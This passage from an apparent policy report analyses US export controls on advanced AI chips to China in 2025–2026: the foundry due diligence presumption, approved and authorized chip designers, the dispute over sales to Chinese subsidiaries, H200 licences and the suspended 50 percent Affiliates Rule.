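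A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption needs a license to ship the chip to any country. This worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released three days earlier. BIS aimed the presumption mainly at shipments from a foundry to a chip designer or packaging company. Resellers do not have to apply the presumption, and it does not cover complete servers.

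### Three ways to overcome it

A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- An approved or authorized designer provides a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, and these figures put it outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
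- An approved packaging company packages the chip and attests that it is below the same limit.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text omits 2028, so read literally, the limit returns to 30 billion that year, which is probably a drafting mistake. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

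To estimate the number of transistors on a die, the company multiplies the die's area by the number the process can fit into a square millimeter. This usually overestimates the count, so if the estimate is below the limit, the true number is too. In close cases, the company can use design software to count the transistors in the design file. It then adds up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer cannot get around the limit by splitting a large chip into several small ones.

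BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies. They include TSMC and Samsung, which are also foundries, and specialists such as ASE and Amkor.

Chinese designers cannot become approved or authorized, but the rule as issued let them use the two packaging-based routes. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC could clear some Chinese designs by checking their technical characteristics, and some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to its 7-nanometer process until November 2026. The rule therefore limited how powerful each packaged chip could be but did not cut Chinese companies off from advanced foundries.

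None of these routes helps with chips that actually belong in 3A090.a, such as the H100. For these chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had created a license exception for shipments for development, production and storage to private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as they have no headquarters or ultimate parent there. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule restricted the exception to 3A090.a chips from approved or authorized designers.

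### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer is a company that BIS has listed after a review by several government agencies. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Tesla and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. To join, a company must describe its ownership, its ties to governments and armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to design, and must agree to let American officials inspect its premises. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country are not eligible, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

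An authorized designer has not been through this review. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly American allies and partners. It cannot be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have its ultimate parent there, and it must agree to give the foundry certain information to pass on to BIS. Originally, meeting these conditions was enough until April 13, 2026. After that, a company also had to apply for approval, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied.

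BIS created this status because most of the foundries' revenue comes from these places, and it did not want to hold up all of that business while it reviewed applications. But under this status, BIS initially trusted designers largely because of where they were based.

The foundry has to complete a customer vetting form for each authorized designer. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Several of them seem to be aimed at shell companies:

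- Does the company lack a website, or use an email address without its own domain name?
- Do public records contradict what it says about its business, for example by showing only a few employees?
- Has it ordered more than a company of its size would need?
- Is a freight forwarder the final destination?
- Do payments come from third countries with no other role in the deal?

Other questions ask whether any company in the designer's corporate hierarchy is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and whether the designer shares senior managers or lead engineers with a party on the US government's screening lists.

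Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form with the designer's name and address, the names of the chips it made for the designer that fall under 3A090.a or that it must presume do, and how many it sold. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025. BIS gave this job to the foundries because many companies design such chips but only a few can make them. The reports may help BIS notice an unfamiliar company that is buying a surprising number of chips, but they arrive after the chips have shipped, too late to stop a bad order.

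### One order from an unknown designer

Suppose a startup in Singapore, registered eight months ago, asks TSMC to make a 7-nanometer chip. The startup describes the chip as a video processor with a TPP of 1,500, which is too low for 3A090. Before 2025, TSMC could have accepted the data sheet if it saw no red flags. Under the new rule, as issued, the order goes as follows.

1. TSMC checks the manufacturing process. At 7 nanometers the chip is advanced, so TSMC must presume that it is a data center chip in 3A090.a.
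2. TSMC looks up the designer. The startup is not on the approved list, and it cannot be an authorized designer because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Its data sheet therefore does not overcome the presumption.
3. TSMC asks who will package the chip. If the startup wants bare dies sent to a packaging company in Malaysia that is not on the approved list, TSMC needs a license, however harmless the chip may be.
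4. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it estimates the number of transistors. Say the die measures 200 square millimeters and the process fits 90 million transistors into each one. That gives 200 × 90 million = 18 billion, which is below the limit, so TSMC can attest to this and overcome the presumption.
5. If the package is to hold two of these dies, the total is 36 billion. TSMC then needs a license unless a more exact count brings the figure below 30 billion.

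Before the rule, the government would have had to show that the chip met the thresholds of 3A090, which might require a sample of a product already out of reach in someone's data center. Now TSMC must obtain a specified kind of evidence before it ships the chip. If it ships without that evidence or a license, BIS would probably only need to prove that the chip was advanced and that TSMC did not have a valid attestation. Customers therefore have less to gain by lying, and foundries lose most of the advantage they might gain from not asking questions.

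The procedure does less to reveal who the chip is for. A package with a single die passes the transistor test even if the startup is buying it for Huawei. TSMC must still follow the Entity List and red-flag rules, but it has no better way than before to discover that the startup is buying for Huawei.

A startup in Taipei would have had an easier time. It could have become an authorized designer, and its data sheet would then have been enough for TSMC to ship bare dies to a packaging company outside China that the startup chose. A front company with a respectable website and a local owner could probably answer "no" to all 21 questions. This seems the weakest part of the rule, which is presumably why BIS meant it to be temporary.

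### The industry's objections

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American industry by revenue, asked BIS for several changes. Its main request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it said were unlikely to be useful for training AI. The association suggested that if BIS was worried about small chips combined with high-bandwidth memory, it could limit the exemption to chips without that memory.

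The association also asked for exemptions for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes, and for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A customer typically gets a few hundred dies from such a wafer. The association proposed a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. Exempting 600 dies would carry little risk, since the Sophgo case involved nearly three million, but 10 full wafers could hold considerably more than 600.

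Another objection is that the attestation comes too early. When an approved packaging company is to provide it, the foundry must have it before shipping the wafers. The package does not exist yet, so the packaging company can only attest to a plan. This objection seems right, and the timing is a problem for enforcement as well as for the industry, since a customer could change the plan later.

The association wanted BIS to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the foundry make the chip evenly. It also wanted BIS to treat subsidiaries of approved packaging companies as approved, or at least to accept the parent's attestation for a packaging site in a D:5 country. That last request is harder to grant because BIS wants reliable information about what leaves the packaging plant, and a parent company in another country may not have it.

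### Whether the rule still applied after May 2025

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left the status of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule unclear. The presumption was in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, but the worldwide license requirement was in the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could argue that it still had to presume that the Singapore startup's chip was in 3A090.a, but no longer needed a license to send it to a company in Singapore without a Chinese parent. On that reading, the presumption would not stop a front company there from getting the chip.

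BIS seems to have considered the rule in force. In April 2026, six days before designers' applications for approval were due, it extended the deadline to December 31, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that companies needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. A company that applied on the last day could remain an authorized designer until late June 2027, more than two years after the rule took effect. The extension changed only the date and addressed none of the association's requests.

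John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler on August 6, 2026, asking for a clear answer. He supported the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but warned of another case like Sophgo's if foundries concluded that they could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without these checks. As far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule. He proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming the license requirement or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. He also asked whether BIS had found any diversion by companies that had not followed the rule.

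BIS kept the presumption when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it also narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorized.

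## May 2025 to May 2026: rules left unenforced and sales to Chinese subsidiaries

The AI Diffusion Rule, which supplied the license requirement behind the foundry rule, also moved the headquarters test for 3A090.a chips to another part of the EAR. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it did not say what would happen to the test. Some officials and export control specialists concluded that server makers could now supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in most countries without a license. BIS rejected this view in guidance it published on May 31, 2026. In the meantime, it had begun to consider licenses to export the H200 to China itself.

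### How the headquarters test moved

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but gave exporters until May 15 to comply. It extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips and computers containing them worldwide. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. The first was exempt from licensing, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, faced a presumption of denial.

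Before this rule, the headquarters test was in § 744.23. Once exports to every country needed a license, a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries was redundant, which is presumably why BIS took the 3A090.a chips out of § 744.23(a)(3) and merged the test into the worldwide requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). It did not move the weaker chips in 3A090.b.

Two days before the compliance date, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS objected that the rule's "new requirements" would have burdened companies and that it would have offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission, and later a replacement rule. The announcement did not mention Chinese subsidiaries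 abroad. It also did not change the text of the EAR, which still had the worldwide license requirement in § 742.6 and no headquarters test for 3A090.a chips in § 744.23.

BIS did not publish a replacement in the following year. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that the administration twice drafted rules that would have settled the question of subsidiaries.

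The table shows what applied to a sale of .a chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

| From | Provision requiring a license | Position of BIS |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | § 744.23(a)(3) | Enforced |
| January 13, 2025 | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | Compliance with the new rule due on May 15 |
| May 13, 2025 | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | AI Diffusion Rule not enforced; nothing said about subsidiaries |
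| May 31, 2026 | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | Enforced, and in force since 2023 |

### Whether sales to subsidiaries became lawful

Suppose the Hangzhou cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary orders its 100 servers in September 2025. The server maker's lawyer finds that § 744.23 no longer covers servers with H100 chips. Section 742.6 does cover them, but BIS has announced that it is not enforcing the rule that added this requirement. Hawkins writes that most people expected BIS to keep enforcing the controls on the 45 countries restricted since 2023. Malaysia was not one of those countries, so the lawyer might well conclude that the sale needs no license.

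Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, made this argument publicly on the day of the guidance. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quote him calling the gap "a HUGE problem" because it let subsidiaries abroad buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful than the H200. Some Trump administration officials privately agreed that no license requirement was in effect. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", dated May 29, 2026, had set out the same reasoning and spread quickly through the government.

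BIS says there was never a gap, because the decision not to enforce applied only to what the AI Diffusion Rule had added, and the headquarters test predated that rule and had only been moved within the regulations. A BIS official who spoke anonymously to Hawkins said that any company that had shipped AI chips to Chinese firms without a license had violated the controls, even if it shipped them before the guidance.

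What BIS and exporters did during the year gives some support to BIS's reading. The H200 rule of January 2026 "maintains" a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, which would be strange if they did not need a license. Some exporters also kept applying for licenses, for example to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. But a presumption of denial is a review policy, which describes how BIS treats an application and does not by itself oblige anyone to apply. BIS's reading also splits a single paragraph of § 742.6 into a part that it enforces, for Chinese-owned customers, and a part that it does not, for everyone else. BIS is probably right about what it meant to do, but a server maker had only the published text to go by, and the May 2025 announcement made no exception for the headquarters test.

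Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated May 12, concludes that it was, and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Commerce had argued that it was only informing the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, as a first step toward formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not final, but found that the order not to enforce was final because it applied to everyone and Commerce had identified no further steps in deciding whether to enforce.

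The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concludes from the decision that no legally valid action had exempted companies from complying. If so, the Malaysian subsidiary's purchase needed a license all along. BIS's narrower account would also be wrong, because an independent Malaysian company's purchase would still have been subject to the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO did not discuss subsidiaries, and it cannot make BIS enforce a rule. But its reasoning suggests that these sales are better described as "unenforced" than "lawful", because a promise not to enforce a requirement does not repeal it.

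The dispute mattered less for Nvidia's own sales. A company official told Freifeld and Potkin that the Commerce Department had separately sent Nvidia a letter requiring licenses. AMD, its main American competitor, is also under its own controls. But other companies assemble most of these chips into servers, and the letter to Nvidia did not determine what those companies could sell.

### What is known about purchases in that year

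No one has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought. The most widely repeated figure, "hundreds of thousands", comes from one unnamed person in the chip industry. Freifeld and Potkin describe this person as having deep knowledge of the supply chain, but wrote that the true number was unclear. Asia Times later attributed the figure to "industry estimates cited by Reuters", which makes it sound better supported than it is.

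McGuire thought Chinese companies had "very likely" bought the chips at scale. Five days after the guidance, Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred and that officials were looking into it. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always behaved as if the loophole did not exist. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and it may not know about every sale by a server maker or reseller.

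The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, notes in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that purchase orders to Southeast Asia had surged over the year. This is only indirect evidence of large sales to Chinese subsidiaries, because orders would also rise if independent companies were building data centers there. FDD goes further and sees "clear evidence" that companies tied to the Chinese military gained computing power. It relies partly on a New York Times report about procurement documents, which show that the military sought Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began. The documents do not show that the chips came through subsidiaries abroad.

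Some sales probably took place, since Chinese companies wanted the chips and at least some sellers' advisers thought the sales were legal. The total could be in the hundreds of thousands, but that figure rests on one person's estimate. Whether these sales count as diversion depends on which reading of the rules is right.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the guidance on a Sunday, two days after the date on the anonymous memo. It wrote that it had recently been asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, and that "The answer is yes." The headquarters test still applied to 3A090.a chips everywhere outside the United States, apart from a few license exceptions. BIS still did not enforce the worldwide requirement for other customers. An independent company in Malaysia could therefore still buy the servers freely, and a front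 company there could still try to pass as independent.

Moolenaar, a Republican, welcomed the guidance in a statement from the House Select Committee on China (2026). He argued that a Chinese company is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws wherever it operates, and praised the administration for closing "this loophole". Senators Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, criticized the administration because its policies might have inadvertently let the chips reach Chinese companies. Moolenaar and the senators all assume there was a gap to close, which BIS denies.

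#### Chips already in data centers

If BIS is right, some data centers abroad may hold unlawfully sold chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bans servicing an item with knowledge of a violation. Read strictly, it could stop a technician from replacing a failed part in a server that contains those chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has avoided that result for now. "Until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) takes this to include data centers that received chips without a valid license.

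BIS did not define "bona fide operator", and several companies often share the work of running a data center. One may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may rent the servers to customers. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, reads the paragraph as a limited exception to General Prohibition 10 and thinks "bona fide operator" could cover more than one of these companies. It advises operators to recheck their obligations before taking on new customers, adding capacity or changing their services.

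This was generous to the buyers. A subsidiary that had bought Blackwell servers could keep training AI models on them, which the headquarters test was meant to prevent. FDD wants the Commerce Department to begin revoking access to chips that Chinese firms obtained unlawfully. That would be hard to enforce at a data center in another country, especially if the buyer had reason to think the sale was legal. But BIS could at least have prohibited repairs and software support, which would have made the servers less useful over time.

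#### Past sales

The guidance does not explicitly describe the earlier sales as violations, but this seems to follow from the claim that the requirement had existed since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security also referred readers to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises companies that may have broken the rule to consider using this procedure.

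A server maker that had sold to a Chinese subsidiary then had to decide whether to disclose the sale to BIS. Disclosure would largely concede that BIS was right and could lead to a penalty of up to twice the value of the sale. If the company kept quiet and BIS found the sale, the company would lose the credit it might have received for disclosing it. It could still argue that BIS had not given fair notice, and the disagreement among officials would help its case.

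Written confirmation from BIS would help much more. The anonymous memo says that BIS gave a company a "written advisory opinion" in spring 2026 confirming that most sales to Chinese customers abroad needed no license, but it includes no evidence. The BIS official told Hawkins that this was false. Asked whether the agency had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said only that BIS was reviewing its records.

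The guidance added no new checks for sellers, and it did not address the similar doubt about the foundry rule.

### January 2026: case-by-case licenses for the H200

President Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China. According to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), the administration wanted American companies to compete with Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers in their home market. BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

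The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, well within the rule's limit of 21,000. It exchanges data with its memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second (its memory bandwidth), against a limit of 6,500. The rule also names AMD's MI325X. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This keeps manufacturers from designing new chips to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and H800.

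Because the policy covers only exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to come to the United States for testing before they go to China. A direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

#### The volume cap

The rule's summary states the 50 percent cap in products shipped, but the regulation's text measures it in total TPP. The regulation counts sales in the United States from the day the chip first went on sale there until the date of the application.

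Suppose Nvidia has sold one million H200s in the United States. The limit is then

0.5 × 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 7.916 billion TPP,

which is 500,000 H200s. Because every H200 has the same TPP, counting chips gives the same result. The running total makes the cap fairly loose for a chip that has been on the market for a while, since years of American sales count toward it.

Applicants must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Like the cap, these conditions protect supply in the United States but do little to control who uses the chips in China.

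#### Testing and customer checks

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It confirms the chip's computing power, memory and data rates, and may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. Testing should catch a seller who ships chips more powerful than the license allows, but it cannot show whether the customer is who it claims to be.

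Other conditions address that problem. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also describe the recipient's physical security and how the recipient screens its own customers. A recipient that rents out computing power may not give remote access to military users or companies on the Entity List. It also needs permission from BIS to share the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the model) with a user not named in the application.

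This information is far more than a seller would learn from an ordinary purchase order, but most of it comes from the Chinese recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it does not describe any inspections of data centers in China, where American officials would have trouble making surprise visits.

In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would let Congress block such licenses by joint resolution, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would also prohibit exports of chips above a certain level of computing power to countries of concern. Representative Brian Mast compared its restrictions to those on sales of military equipment.

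### Licenses and deliveries

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200. But Kessler told a House committee on July 14 that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial".

By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said in December that China was rejecting the H200 in favor of its own chips. In June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) still described the Chinese authorities as blocking domestic AI companies from buying US-approved chips.

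They relented a little over the summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. A few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments soon.

Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese processors. This fits poorly with the American rule, which favors sales to China over sales to Chinese companies' data centers abroad. Shipping the chips to Hong Kong may satisfy both governments. Chinese regulators told companies they could do so because Hong Kong has its own customs system, while American export rules treat it as part of China.

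### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

A Chinese company that can buy the H200 with a license has less reason to buy from a smuggler, who may charge more and cannot offer a warranty. Each licensed sale also gives the US government the customer's name and a list of remote users. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson making a similar point in July 2025 about the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The spokesperson said the government had "full visibility" over every sale. That is true of the first sale, but it is less clear that the government can see what happens to the chips afterward.

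Legal sales also exclude some of the buyers with the strongest motives. The Chinese military and companies on the Entity List would still have to use front companies or get the chips from a licensed buyer. FDD notes that parts of China's defense industry had asked for the same model, the H200, and its *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that even small sales are a serious risk. Companies that want Blackwell chips also have no legal way to import them, and H200s may not satisfy a developer whose American competitors use much faster chips.

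The effect probably depends on the buyer. A large internet company with a reputation to protect might give up gray-market H200s once it can get enough legally, while a military laboratory would not. But the Chinese government's import limits leave much of the internet companies' demand unmet. No one appears to have measured whether smuggling fell after January 2026, and the roughly 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August were too few to make much difference.

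## September 2025 onward: the 50 percent ownership rule and its suspension

Companies on the Entity List have little chance of getting a license for advanced AI chips, but for years a separate company they owned could buy them in its own name. BIS tried to stop this on September 29, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, after trade talks with China, and the suspension now runs until January 10, 2027.

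### Why a list of names invites new companies

The Entity List identifies companies by name and address. Many sellers check it with software that searches the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the lists of several US agencies. A search for a newly registered company returns no match, even if a listed company owns it.

Before September 2025, BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard. Restrictions on a listed company covered its branches in the same country, which are legally part of the company, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that listed companies could evade the restrictions by creating new foreign companies. BIS then had to add each one to the list by name. Each addition requires specific facts about the company, a majority vote of an interagency committee, and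 a notice in the Federal Register. Registering another company is usually much quicker, so BIS was likely to lag behind.

The Treasury Department had long dealt with the same problem in its financial sanctions by treating a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least 50 percent of it. BIS adopted this approach for export controls.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS treats an unlisted foreign company as listed if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, individually or in total. The rule counts owners that are on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, or under certain Treasury sanctions. *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that stakes held by parties on different lists are added together. The rule does not apply to companies in the United States.

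BIS gives an example with two listed owners. Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 percent. Together they own

35 + 15 = 50 percent,

so Company C is covered. Company A needs a license for everything subject to the EAR and faces a presumption of denial, while Company B faces milder restrictions. Company C gets the stricter treatment, and would even if the two owners swapped stakes.

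Company C in turn owns half of Company D. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives the listed owners an economic interest in Company D of only

0.50 × 0.50 = 25 percent.

Company D is still covered because BIS already treats Company C as listed, and Company C owns half of it. Davis Polk compares this to a light switch because each company in the chain is either treated as listed or not. If it is, its entire stake in the next company counts as listed ownership.

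The same method can leave out a company in which a listed party has a much larger interest. In Davis Polk's example, a listed company owns 49 percent of a second company, which owns 60 percent of a third. The listed company also owns the other 40 percent of the third company directly. Its economic interest in the third company is therefore

0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.694,

or about 69 percent. Under Treasury's method, however, the second company is off, so its 60 percent does not count. Only the direct 40 percent is left, and the third company is not covered.

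BIS's guidance confirms the result for Company D but does not expressly address this second situation. Davis Polk expects BIS to follow Treasury, which seems right because BIS wrote that it was adopting Treasury's existing rule. But the phrase "directly or indirectly" could also support multiplying the ownership stakes, so a seller with such a customer would be wise to ask BIS before selling.

### Unknown owners and minority stakes

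Suppose a server maker learns that a distributor in Thailand has a listed Chinese shareholder, but the distributor will not say how large the stake is. Under Red Flag 29, a new warning sign in BIS's guidance, the server maker must either determine the percentage, get a license or identify a license exception. A license application must name the listed owner and describe what the applicant did to determine the percentage. If BIS finds that total listed ownership is below 50 percent, it returns the application and notes that no license is required.

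If the server maker finds that the stake is 30 percent and there are no other listed owners, the Affiliates Rule does not require a license. BIS still considers a significant minority stake a red flag, as it does shared board members and other signs of control, and the server maker must then check that the goods are not really for the listed shareholder. But Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) reports that BIS confirmed in its FAQs that control alone does not make a company subject to the rule. A listed company could therefore reduce its stake to 49 percent, keep choosing the managers, and escape the automatic restriction. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

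Red Flag 29 applies only to a seller with "knowledge" that a listed party is among the owners. A seller who knows of no listed owner can still violate the rule, because BIS can enforce Entity List requirements without proving that the seller knew (strict liability). The seller's knowledge does affect the size of the penalty.

### The arguments for and against the rule

The main arguments for the rule came from BIS, whose head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the agency was "closing the loopholes". BIS argued that the rule would prevent evasion through new companies and reduce the need to list them one by one. It also thought the extra work for exporters would be manageable, because they should already be checking for 50 percent ownership under Treasury's sanctions.

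Exporters' lawyers objected mostly to the practical burden. BIS acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer include every restricted company, so sellers would have to research who owned their customers as well as screen the customers' names. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warned that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and doubted that anyone could comply fully if BIS penalized sellers for owners that a good tool had missed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* asks how much research BIS expects when nothing suggests a problem, and what BIS will do with a license application if it can't determine the ownership either.

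BIS estimated that the rule would add only 245 license applications a year. That figure measures little of the burden, since most of the work lies in checking customers who turn out not to need a license. The timing added to the burden because the rule took effect immediately and, as Davis Polk noted a week later, a lapse in government funding had stopped most licensing at BIS. BIS (2025) had pointed out in its press release that exporters can always apply for a license, but that option was of little use for several weeks.

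The objections are strongest for companies that sell thousands of ordinary products to small customers, and weaker for sellers of AI servers. An order for 100 servers is worth tens of millions of dollars, so the seller can reasonably spend a few days investigating the buyer's shareholders.

### The suspension

*BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025) describes the suspension as part of an exchange with China. These objections did not prompt it. President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview on October 30, before BIS had published anything. In return, China suspended restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, as *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One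 Year, Effective November 10* (Blank Rome, 2025) reports. It had introduced them on October 9, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule.

BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed all the rule's changes from the EAR on November 10, 2025, and scheduled their return for a year later. The only reason the notice gave was that BIS would keep evaluating the national security and foreign policy interests involved. BIS also wrote that it had not considered the public comments on the rule.

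In September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and announced that the two countries would extend the Busan arrangement to January 10, 2027 (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to the same date. BIS gave no reason for this change either, and it had still not considered the comments. China extended its own pause on rare earth restrictions at the same time (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). The Affiliates Rule will automatically come back into force in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. Bessent has said that Washington is open to continuing the arrangement.

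The suspension gives listed companies 14 months to buy through subsidiaries that the rule would have covered, or to sell shares in those subsidiaries until they own less than half. The suspension is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that the old standard did not adequately protect national security, although the government may have judged that access to rare earths mattered more.

BIS went back to its old standard during the suspension, but its statements about foreign branches conflict. The Affiliates Rule's preamble states that a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia had previously been outside the Entity List restrictions unless BIS listed it separately or the goods were intended for the company in China. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the agency updated on the day the suspension began, treat branches as part of the listed company and apply the restrictions wherever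 that company is located. The FAQs are stricter, so a cautious seller would follow them.

### Three buyers under the ownership and headquarters tests

The Affiliates Rule depends on whether a buyer's owners are on a list, regardless of their country, while the headquarters test depends only on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based.

The table applies both rules to buyers of servers with H100 chips. It assumes, as BIS does, that the headquarters test has applied continuously since 2023. Morrison Foerster explains that since November 19, 2026, such servers have needed a license for Malaysia and Singapore regardless of who owns the buyer, with an exception for certain buyers with a US headquarters or parent. The table does not include that requirement.

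| Buyer | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary, wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese firm | Not covered | Covered |
| Singapore company, 30 and 25 percent owned by two listed Chinese firms | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Malaysian company whose registered owner is a nominee for an unlisted Chinese firm | Not covered | Covered, if the seller has "knowledge" |
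| Malaysian company whose registered owner is a nominee for a listed Chinese firm | Probably covered | Covered, if the seller has "knowledge" |

#### The Malaysian subsidiary

The Hangzhou cloud company in the earlier example is not on the Entity List and openly owns all of its Malaysian subsidiary. No listed party has a stake in the subsidiary, so only the headquarters test applies to the subsidiary's order for servers.

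The subsidiary can still buy ordinary office computers without a license, because the headquarters test covers only advanced chips and products that contain them. But if BIS put the Hangzhou company on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were in force, the subsidiary would face its parent's restrictions from the same day. For many listed companies, these restrictions cover everything subject to the EAR.

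#### The Singapore company

A listed firm in Shenzhen owns 30 percent of a data center company in Singapore, a listed firm in Beijing owns 25 percent, and a Singaporean investor owns the remaining 45 percent. Neither Chinese firm owns half, but together they own

30 + 25 = 55 percent,

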